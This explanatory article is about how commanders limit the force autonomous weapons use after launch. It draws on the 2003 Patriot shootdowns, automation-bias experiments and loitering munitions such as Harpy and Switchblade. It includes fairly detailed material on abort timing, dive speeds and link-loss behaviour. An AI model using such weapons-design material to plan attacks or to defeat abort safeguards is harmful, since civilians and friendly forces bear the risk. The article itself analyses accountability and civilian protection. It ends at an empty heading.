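# Controlling how much force an autonomous weapon uses after launch

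## What a commander decides at launch and what the weapon decides afterwards

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A person decides where and when to release it, and its sensors and software can then carry the attack through to the explosion. The amount of force therefore depends partly on what the commander decides before launch and partly on processing that happens minutes or hours later, in a place the commander may never see.

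No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, the most commonly cited one comes from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09 describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026) notes that the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so a second computer checking the first would not count. The definition also includes supervised autonomous weapons, which a human watches and can stop, but which don't need the human's approval to attack.

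The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this wording covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home on radar, some of them decades old. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political motive for that definition, and they keep the broad wording as a base to which people can add detail. The broad wording also seems better for questions about force, because a weapon that can't understand its commander's intent can still hit too hard or too often, and somebody has to turn that intent into settings for it.

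An ordinary homing missile usually falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Center for a New American Security's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) explains that a person launches such a missile at a particular target, and the missile only steers towards it. Its seeker has a narrow field of view and little time to look for anything else. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons similarly distinguishes a particular formation that the attacking personnel have identified themselves from a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon that chooses targets from such a class still counts as autonomous.

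When a weapon "decides" something, its software computes a result from sensor data, and people remain answerable for letting it do so. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that a human always makes the decision to attack, whatever technical tasks a machine performs.

### One attack from approval to detonation

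In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants to silence three truck-mounted rocket launchers that fire from somewhere in a wooded valley and then move. She approves launching four loitering munitions, explosive drones that circle an area before diving on a target. Her staff enter the corners of a five-by-eight-kilometre search area, a thirty-minute time limit and a stored description of the launcher. Each drone carries one warhead.

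The drones fly to the valley and begin to search. A camera or heat sensor picks up objects, and software compares each with the stored description. If the match is close enough, the software treats the object as a target. If several objects match, it ranks them by a rule its designers chose. It then picks an aim point, the exact spot on or near the target where the weapon strikes, such as the cab, the launch tubes or the ground beside the truck. The drone dives, and the fuze sets off the warhead on contact.

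Military planners divide such an attack into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood argue that it matters which of these stages a machine performs. They are much less concerned about software that tracks a launcher a person has already identified than about software that finds the launcher on its own, and they see further concerns when a machine has full control of engagement and assessment. A drone that has blown itself up cannot assess whether the launcher still works, so the next drone may attack a wreck unless something else checks first.

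How late a human can change the outcome depends mostly on the radio link. If the drones have no link, the last chance is at launch. If they have one and an operator is watching, the last chance comes somewhere in the dive, because an abort (a human command or automatic rule that ends an attack already under way) takes time to arrive and the drone needs height to turn away. Jamming, distance or a ridge can cut the link much earlier, in which case the last chance passes without anyone knowing it at the time.

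The CNAS talk classified these arrangements by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop has to approve before the machine continues, a human on the loop can step in, and a human out of the loop can do neither. Losing the communications link in mid-flight can move the human from on the loop to out of it. CNAS also named jammed communications as one of the main reasons a military might want autonomous weapons, so the conditions that make these weapons attractive often also take away the operator's power to stop them.

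Militaries have mostly avoided the difficulty of controlling force after launch by keeping existing autonomous weapons close to their operators. The ICRC reports that humans supervise almost all of these weapons in real time, that many do not move, and that militaries use most of them only where there are no civilians. It also sees growing investment in offensive types, including loitering munitions, and in weapons that can attack a wider range of targets.

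### Why the commander does not know what the weapon will strike

The stored description in the example is a target profile, which the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. According to the ICRC, a profile typically contains the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction. Because a profile describes a type of object, it cannot distinguish the launcher that shelled the brigade on Tuesday from another unit's launcher of the same model.

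For this reason the user cannot say in advance exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) call this a core problem, which arises because the environment triggers the weapon, in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC. In the example, the commander authorises attacks within an area of forty square kilometres for thirty minutes, and any vehicle that drives through with the right signature can trigger a strike.

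Better recognition software reduces only part of this uncertainty. Good sensors and rigorous testing make the software less likely to mistake a timber lorry for a launcher. But even if it never made that mistake, the commander would still not know whether the drone would find the launcher in an empty clearing or in a farmyard with a family indoors.

A profile is more useful for some objects than for others. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to share an enemy submarine's signature, whereas utility trucks that soldiers have taken over look like the trucks in which civilians flee. An attack can also go wrong because the profile covers objects that are not lawful targets, the sensor misreads the scene, the software or fuze triggers wrongly, or the strike misses.

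### The parts of the level of force

The level of force is how much destructive effect the weapon uses. It has five parts, and a different person or mechanism may set each one. In the table, an engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target.

| Part | What it changes | What settles it in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead or fuze setting | The size of the blast and where it goes. A burst above the ground spreads fragments widely; a short delay puts the explosion inside the target | The manufacturer: one warhead, which explodes on contact |
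| Aim point | Which part of the target takes the blast, and what stands next to it | Software, before and during the dive |
| Munitions per target | How many warheads land on one object | A rule in the software, or a limit the staff enter |
| Number of engagements | How many attacks take place in all | The number of matching objects that appear, up to four |
| Stopping or holding fire | Whether an attack begins, and whether it goes on | The operator, the time limit or a rule in the software |

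Even when each drone carries one fixed warhead, the amount of force can vary after launch. The four drones in the valley can produce anything from no explosions to four. They can all dive on one launcher, or three can each hit a different launcher while the fourth searches for another match that the commander never had in mind. The damage also depends on the aim point. A hit on the cab may disable the truck, while a hit on loaded launch tubes may set off the rockets in an explosion that could be far larger than the drone's own.

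Proposals for regulation deal mostly with quantities that a planner can cap. The ICRC wants a limit on the number of strikes in a single operation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group in Geneva, lists possible restrictions on the number of engagements, target types, duration and area. A cap on strikes limits the total destruction but does little to protect the house next to the first launcher struck.

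### Commander's intent, and how force departs from it

Commander's intent is the result a commander wants and the limits she sets on how to reach it. In the valley, she wants the launchers silent before her infantry cross at dawn, and no damage to the village at the southern end. Officers state their intent so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. A lieutenant who finds the launchers wrecked and abandoned will see that attacking them gains nothing. The drone has only a target profile, a boundary and a time limit, so it will dive on the wrecked launchers unless somebody foresaw them, wrote a rule for them and fitted a sensor that can tell them from working ones.

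An autonomous weapon can depart from its commander's intent by striking the wrong target, such as a timber lorry that matches the target profile. It can also strike the right target but do too much harm around it, as when a launcher's crew has parked it against the wall of a clinic. The US policy term "unintended engagement" covers damage to people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

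A strike can also hit the right target after circumstances have changed. An attack that made sense at launch may no longer do so if the target's crew has since surrendered or a ceasefire has taken effect. The ICRC notes that a person's legal protection can change within seconds, and that a civilian vehicle an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while the army is using it. Such changes become more likely as the area grows and the operation lasts longer. The categories can overlap. If refugees stop beside the targeted launcher ten minutes after the weapon is launched, the strike comes after a change and also does too much harm around the target.

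It is important to distinguish these departures because they need different remedies. A weapon with a perfect classifier would not strike the lorry, but it would still dive on the launcher by the clinic. A smaller warhead or a different aim point might spare the clinic, but neither would protect a crew that has surrendered. To protect that crew, either a person or system has to notice the surrender in time, or the commander has to allow so little time between launch and strike that a surrender in that period is unlikely.

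The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The people who plan or launch the attack must estimate both, though lawyers dispute when they must do so for an autonomous weapon.

At launch, the commander lacks facts that affect both civilian harm and military advantage. Civilian harm depends on where the launcher is standing and who is nearby. Destroying the launcher after the infantry have crossed also gives her less military advantage than destroying it before. The ICRC concludes that she must be satisfied about every strike that could occur in the area while the weapon is active. Many strikes are possible across forty square kilometres in thirty minutes, and reducing the area or the time is the most direct way to make the judgement manageable.

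A commander's intent can also be stricter than the law, so a lawful strike may still be one she did not want. For example, she may forbid any damage to a bridge because she needs it tomorrow, even where the law would let her destroy it.

### Control before launch, during flight and in the software

Before launch, the commander can choose the weapon and the number of drones, set the search area and time limit, and find out whether civilians are present. These limits need no radio link afterwards, but they depend on what she knew at launch and on the drone measuring its position correctly. If an enemy sends it false navigation signals, the drone may leave the search area while its software still places it inside.

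Control during flight lets an operator use newer information. The operator can call off the dive if the link works, the picture is clear enough to show the clinic, and there is time to react. The ICRC warns that some weapons select and attack targets too fast for any human to step in.

Controls built into the software work without a communications link or an operator who reacts quickly. A rule might stop the dive when people appear near the launcher, or move the aim point away from a building. Such rules can respond only to situations the designers foresaw and things the sensor can measure. If the camera cannot tell a farmer from a soldier at dusk, a rule about farmers does little to protect them. The ICRC does not accept that such technical features alone fulfil the attacker's legal duty to take precautions.

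Boulanin and colleagues instead sort controls into three types: limits on how the weapon may operate, measures that shape its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and human supervision. That suits a lawyer or planner who wants to know what to restrict. Sorting controls by when they apply shows what information each can draw on, and therefore which departures from intent it could prevent.

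The three kinds of control overlap in places. Software enforces the thirty-minute limit, but the commander chose the number for this attack, so it counts as control before launch. If the manufacturer had fixed the limit for every attack, it would count as control by the software. Link loss involves all three kinds. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact continues the attack or breaks it off, and the software applies that decision when the operator no longer can.

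## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: a crew supervising automatic fire

Patriot, a US Army air defence system, puts a radar, missile launchers and a control van in one battery, so its crew rarely has to worry about losing contact with the weapon. In its automatic mode, Patriot is a supervised autonomous weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times, soldiers were watching the screens and could have held fire.

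### How a battery decides to fire

When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, height and speed. The computer then classifies the track by comparing its flight path with stored criteria, much as the drones in the valley compare a truck with a target profile. It may classify the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so threatens the battery. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and a missing reply counts towards classifying the track as hostile.

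The decision to fire at a ballistic missile also depends on where it is predicted to land. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a spokeswoman for US Central Command, which ran the war, said that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on its author's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the system, describes how the crew and computer divide the work in each mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile already in flight. Between detection and launch, the crew is supposed to consider information the radar can't supply, such as where friendly aircraft are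 flying and whether the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when to fire) allow a shot.

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and returning bombers. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because operators have few points at which they can influence the computer's logic short of stopping it. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the mode at all. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles moved too fast for people to handle each step, so units switched to automatic. It seemed to work, and the Army came to rely on it.

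### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, mentions only one missile.

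The symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the track and got no reply. The track met all the criteria, so the crew launched in self-defence.

The board found failures in both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq might have had, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

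According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because the British board believed that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. If the crew had a minute, they could have waited a little. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting might have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

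Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). No commander wanted a British aircraft shot down, but the orders and software settings commanders had approved beforehand allowed it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile launched. Units therefore put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the computer in automatic mode. This precaution depended on everyone remembering that the system could fire automatically once the launchers came off standby.

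On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the computer was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready engaged the false track by itself. It fired a PAC-3, a newer interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

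In Central Command's account, however, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each grew more confident from the others' reports. The centre then ordered two missiles launched. On this account the second launch was a mistaken human order, whereas in Hawley's version nobody meant to fire yet. If Hawley is right, the launch is the clearest case in the war of a weapon exceeding its commander's intent, and an ambiguous relationship between two switches caused it.

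The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than the soldiers thought. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". The second battery's report therefore did not independently confirm the first, because its radar may have helped create the track that both batteries reported.

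It is also unclear how far the soldiers were at fault. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

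### Two wrong engagements in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or loss of life.

Adding the two friendly aircraft gives eleven engagements, 18% of them against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives three in twelve because it also counts a serious accident in which the Patriot did not fire. A Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and its pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and destroyed the radar with a missile.

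The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. That rate matters to a pilot, but the error rate per launch is a better measure of the decision to fire. When a Patriot launched in Iraq, the chance that it was attacking a friendly aircraft was nearly one in five. The board explained that even a low error rate per flight could produce this result, because about sixty batteries were watching tens of thousands of flights, which gave millions of opportunities for a rare misclassification, and there were only nine real targets.

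The board named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating routine was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attack but not a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### Why the crews did not catch the errors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory assigned the question to Hawley and colleagues. They read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

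Their explanation began with how the operator's job was designed. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether a person could do it. An operator who used to track and judge targets now mostly watched a computer do it. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours, and someone who has not been following the air picture can't rebuild it in seconds. Operational tests had already shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but this finding did not reach the training courses. Crews practised set routines, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the posts that controlled firing.

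Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. By 2017 he was more pessimistic and no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be.

*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought the system. Raytheon, the contractor, took soldiers' feedback only when the design was nearly finished and too expensive to change. On this view, even veteran crews might have done little better, because the IFF failures left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. The Tornado shootdown supports that argument, since the crew could not have known about a broken transponder. But a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited a few seconds longer.

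### Experiments on overruling a machine

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments can measure both by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong.

In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest military-themed test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and they published the results in 2024. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in training, and could change their answer. Over-reliance was greater among people who knew a little about AI than among those who knew nothing or a lot.

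In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the civilians in 11.6%. The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23%, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the civilians.

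Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that military education helps people trust machines to the right degree. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. Neither group switched much more for an algorithm than for a human. The rates were 12.1% and 11.1% among the civilians, and the difference was even smaller among the cadets, so much of the apparent deference to machines may be deference to any confident adviser.

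*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger effects. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images flash by, each marked as enemy or civilian, and had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about killing in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 66.7% in the second (423 participants). Accuracy at identifying targets fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, although the robot had told participants it could be wrong.

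These percentages can't be compared with the West Point ones, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. Participants couldn't check the image again and never learned whether they had been right, and no group received the same random advice from a person. The study shows that unsure people follow confident advice from a machine even when lives are supposedly at stake, but it provides little evidence about trained soldiers.

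Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, and when such experts did show the bias in other studies, it was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer.

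The Patriot crews had strong reasons to care, and the British board considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained. But the crews' training had taught them to trust the computer. They also saw its classification first, whereas the people in these experiments formed their own opinion before hearing any advice, which probably makes disagreeing easier. None of the experiments reproduced the crews' hours of boredom. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality.

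### Lohatla, where the gun did not stop

A supervisor can know that something is wrong and still be unable to stop it. On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a computerised twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung away from its line of fire and shot at the soldiers around it, killing nine and wounding fourteen. According to early press accounts, an officer tried and failed to shut the gun down, and it fired until its magazines were empty.

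The cause is in dispute. The gun had reportedly jammed shortly before, and a military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African air defence guns, did not believe the fault was purely mechanical, and recalled seeing a gun swing out of control during trials in the 1990s. Some early reports suggested a software fault.

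Whether a worn part or bad code caused the failure matters for prevention, because inspectors look for worn parts and testers look for bad code. Either way, the soldiers beside the gun needed a means of cutting its power or ammunition that did not depend on whatever had failed. There is no good evidence that the computer at Lohatla had selected anyone as a target, though writers often cite the incident as a robot turning on its masters. The soldiers lost the most basic control over the level of force, the ability to make the weapon cease fire.

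### The case for automatic fire, and the changes after 2003

Despite his criticism, Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who approve each shot will fall behind, and some missiles will land. Failing to fire has also killed people. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Scud because a timing error had built up in its software over a long period of continuous use, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers.

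Human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer had correctly identified it as civilian. *Machine Failing* attributes the mistake more to confusing displays than to distrust of the computer. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a piloted fighter was suspected of shooting them down.

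These cases justify having an automatic mode, but not leaving it on by default. In a mass missile attack, a few seconds' hesitation may lead to more deaths than an occasional false alarm. In Iraq in 2003, missiles were rare and friendly aircraft flew constantly, so the balance of risk was much closer to the reverse. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down when the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

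The US Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, made the first change within days of the second shootdown. It withdrew the units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile usually arrives before permission can be obtained. By luck, no more missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

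The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, sharing information better and giving operators more control. British reviewers wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. The US Army rewrote software and tried moving the firing decision from the two people in the van to a larger team at battalion headquarters. It also began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications, but didn't make their training much longer.

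The new software and command arrangements had mixed results. In a 2006 test of them, Hawley's team saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft much like the real ones in Iraq, and judged that the test unit's training had been inadequate. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg also fired on friendly aircraft, two F/A-18s returning to the strike group, after hours of defending against drones and missiles in the Red Sea. One jet was destroyed and its crew ejected, while the second missile narrowly missed. Task & Purpose reported that an investigation found the incident "preventable". Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that the supposed missile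 carried a friendly marking. Soon afterwards, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship could still fire while the warning was passing through command channels.

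## Loitering munitions: calling off an attack in flight

The operator of a loitering munition may be fifty kilometres away and can reach it only by radio, if at all. A Patriot battery's crew, by contrast, can disable the equipment by hand if it fails to respond to a cease-fire command. CNAS noted that automatic defences generally have this safeguard.

### Harpy, Harop and Switchblade

The Israeli Harpy destroys air defence radars. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 models, the crew enters a route, an area to circle and the radar frequencies to look for before launch, and Harpy can then home in on a matching signal and destroy the transmitter without supervision. The crew does not need to know where any radar is beforehand. The manufacturer's brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (Israel Aerospace Industries, 2025), advertises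 the weapon as "fully autonomous" and lists no way for an operator to abort.

Harpy can break off an attack by itself if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting, and then go back to circling. The enemy's radar crew can therefore stop an attack that Harpy's own crew may be unable to stop. This often suits the attacker, because a silent radar can't guide missiles at aircraft. But the rule depends only on the radar's signal, so it wouldn't stop Harpy from diving on a transmitting radar beside a school.

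It is less clear how armies use Harpy. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concluded that the last human decision is the launch. IAI had told Saxon in 2015 that a person was always in the loop when its weapons acquired targets, although its promotional material described Harpy as finding and attacking radars autonomously. Bode and Watts add that IAI developed a data link for Harpy in the early 2000s, and that outsiders can't verify which mode an army uses. IAI still advertises full autonomy on its website, so Harpy seems to have that capability, even if armies' use of it in combat is unproven.

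Harop is related to Harpy but is larger and has a camera. A satellite link lets the operator select targets throughout the flight, according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* (suppression of enemy air defences). IAI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025) advertises a weapon that searches an area, identifies targets and plans its own attack route, while a remote operator supervises and can abort the attack. IAI does not make clear whether the operator chooses every target or only supervises, so Harop may or may not count as an autonomous weapon.

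IAI sells a smaller model, Mini Harpy, with either an operator in the loop or full autonomy, so the buyer's choice of mode may determine whether anyone can stop a dive. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quoted the company's promise of control "up to the last moment". The last chance to call off an attack must come slightly earlier, because a diving aircraft needs time to turn.

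The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade in two main sizes. The 300 fits in a soldier's backpack and fires pellets forwards, like a shotgun. The 600 carries an anti-armour warhead, and AeroVironment's data sheet *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) lists onboard software that detects and classifies vehicles, aircraft and ships. According to Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, a person must arm the weapon and can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". William Nichols, who ran the US Army's programme, told C4ISRNET in about 2015 that an operator who pulls back on the joystick at least four seconds before detonation can bring the 300 out of its dive and send it against another target.

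| Weapon | Endurance | Warhead | Latest abort by an operator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 hours | No weight in the brochure | None advertised | IAI; Bode and Watts |
| Harop | 9 hours (6 in older reports) | 15 or 23 kg; reports differ | Possible; no time in the brochure | IAI; C4ISRNET; FlightGlobal |
| Mini Harpy | At least 80 minutes | 7 kg | Possible; no time on the product page | IAI |
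| Switchblade 300 | More than 15 minutes | 40 mm, about the size of a grenade | About 4 seconds before detonation | C4ISRNET |
| Switchblade 600 Block 2 | More than 50 minutes | Total payload of 3.2 kg | Possible; no time on the data sheet | AeroVironment |

### The steps of an abort

An abort takes several steps, and the weapon keeps flying during all of them. The camera records the scene and the radio sends it to the operator's screen. The operator notices a problem, such as a child beside the truck, and decides to stop. The command travels back, and the weapon's receiver picks it up. The weapon then has to pull out of its dive before it reaches the target. The abort works only if

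distance when the problem becomes visible ÷ speed ≥ link delay + human judgement + pull-out time.

In an invented example, a drone dives at 30 metres per second, and its camera first shows a child from 600 metres away, 20 seconds before impact. Sending the video down and the command up takes 2 seconds in total, and the operator needs 8 seconds to be sure. That leaves 10 seconds, enough for the drone to climb away easily. A missile flying at 170 metres per second covers the same distance in about 3.5 seconds, so it hits before the operator can be sure.

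AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* gives a pull-out time of two to three seconds for small, fairly slow drones breaking off an attack. These results apply the same example to two real weapons, using three seconds and each weapon's published speed. The Harop figure is its top speed of 417 km/h, from Al Jundi's *Israel unveils new version of the Harop suicide drone*, and its dive speed may differ.

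| Speed | Time to impact from 600 m | Left after link and judgement | Distance at which the problem must be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (invented drone) | 20 s | 10 s | 390 m |
| 51 m/s (Switchblade 600, sprint) | 12 s | 2 s, too little to pull out | 670 m |
| 116 m/s (Harop, top speed) | 5 s | None | 1,500 m |
| 170 m/s (invented missile) | 3.5 s | None | 2,200 m |

The eight seconds allowed for the operator's judgement matter a great deal. AeroVironment's patent allows only 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which is enough to react to something obvious but hardly enough to tell a soldier from a farmer. With 1.5 seconds, the Switchblade pulls out with about five seconds to spare, but the two faster weapons still hit. The missile would probably also need more than three seconds to turn away, because at the same sideways acceleration its turning circle would be 32 times as wide as the drone's.

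Adding the patent's figures for pull-out and reaction gives 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, which is consistent with Nichols's four. The US Army's requirements of January 2022 for this class of weapon, which the reference site GlobalSecurity reproduces in *Switchblade*, also set the last chance to abort at four seconds before impact. They also require that an operator be able to recognise a person from 250 metres away on a clear day. The Switchblade 300 covers that distance in 5.6 seconds at its top speed of 100 miles per hour. A weapon that only just met both requirements would give its operator 1.6 seconds at that speed between recognising a person and the last chance to abort, and nearly five seconds at cruising speed. A slower dive gives the operator more time, but it also gives the enemy longer to drive away or shoot the weapon down.

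The operator also tends to get the clearest view when there is least time to use it. According to the patent, the operator can see the surrounding area and any civilians in it from high up, but a small fixed camera may not show enough detail to tell one vehicle from another. That detail becomes visible during the dive, so AeroVironment suggests that operators sometimes start a dive just to look more closely, intending to break it off.

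Nichols, who was in charge of the weapon, told C4ISRNET that aborts had prevented civilian casualties "on more than a dozen occasions". He declined to say how many of the weapons the troops had received, so nobody can work out a rate. His account is still evidence that soldiers use the abort in combat and that it sometimes works.

### When the link fails

AeroVironment describes a drone that can fly and attack without a link. If it loses contact, it either carries on with what it was doing or switches to a mode that somebody programmed beforehand. A drone already in its dive can finish the attack. The main options carry different risks:

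| Instruction on link loss | Military risk | Civilian risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | It may hit friendly troops who have moved in, or a target the operator was trying to spare | Nobody can stop the dive if civilians appear |
| Return | The target escapes, and an armed weapon flies back towards its own side | It may crash anywhere along the route |
| Circle and wait | It uses up its battery and is exposed to gunfire | Low at first, but the battery eventually runs out over somebody |
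| Dive harmlessly into a chosen spot | The weapon is lost, and the enemy may recover parts of it | The spot may no longer be empty, and the warhead may remain live |
| Self-destruct in the air | The weapon is lost, and the explosion warns the enemy | Fragments fall on whoever is below |

A weapon can return only if it can land safely. The Switchblade 300 can't, and in its 2022 requirements the Army made recovery a goal rather than a minimum.

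Designers have to decide what the drone should do when it receives no radio signal. This is difficult because the operator may be content with the attack, or may be trying to abort it while a hill blocks the signal. If the drone attacks unless it receives an abort, jamming removes the protection that aborting gives civilians. If it attacks only while it keeps receiving permission, an enemy with a good enough jammer can stop every attack.

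The best rule for a lost link probably changes during the flight. If an operator examined and approved a target four seconds before the link failed, finishing the dive is close to what the operator wanted, but nobody has approved a target that the software picked after the link failed. In the valley, the brigade's staff could let approved dives continue and have the remaining drones circle for two minutes, then crash in a field that the staff had checked before launch. The drones would need to record which attacks an operator had approved, and the field would need to stay empty for half an hour.

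### Why jamming favours weapons that need no link

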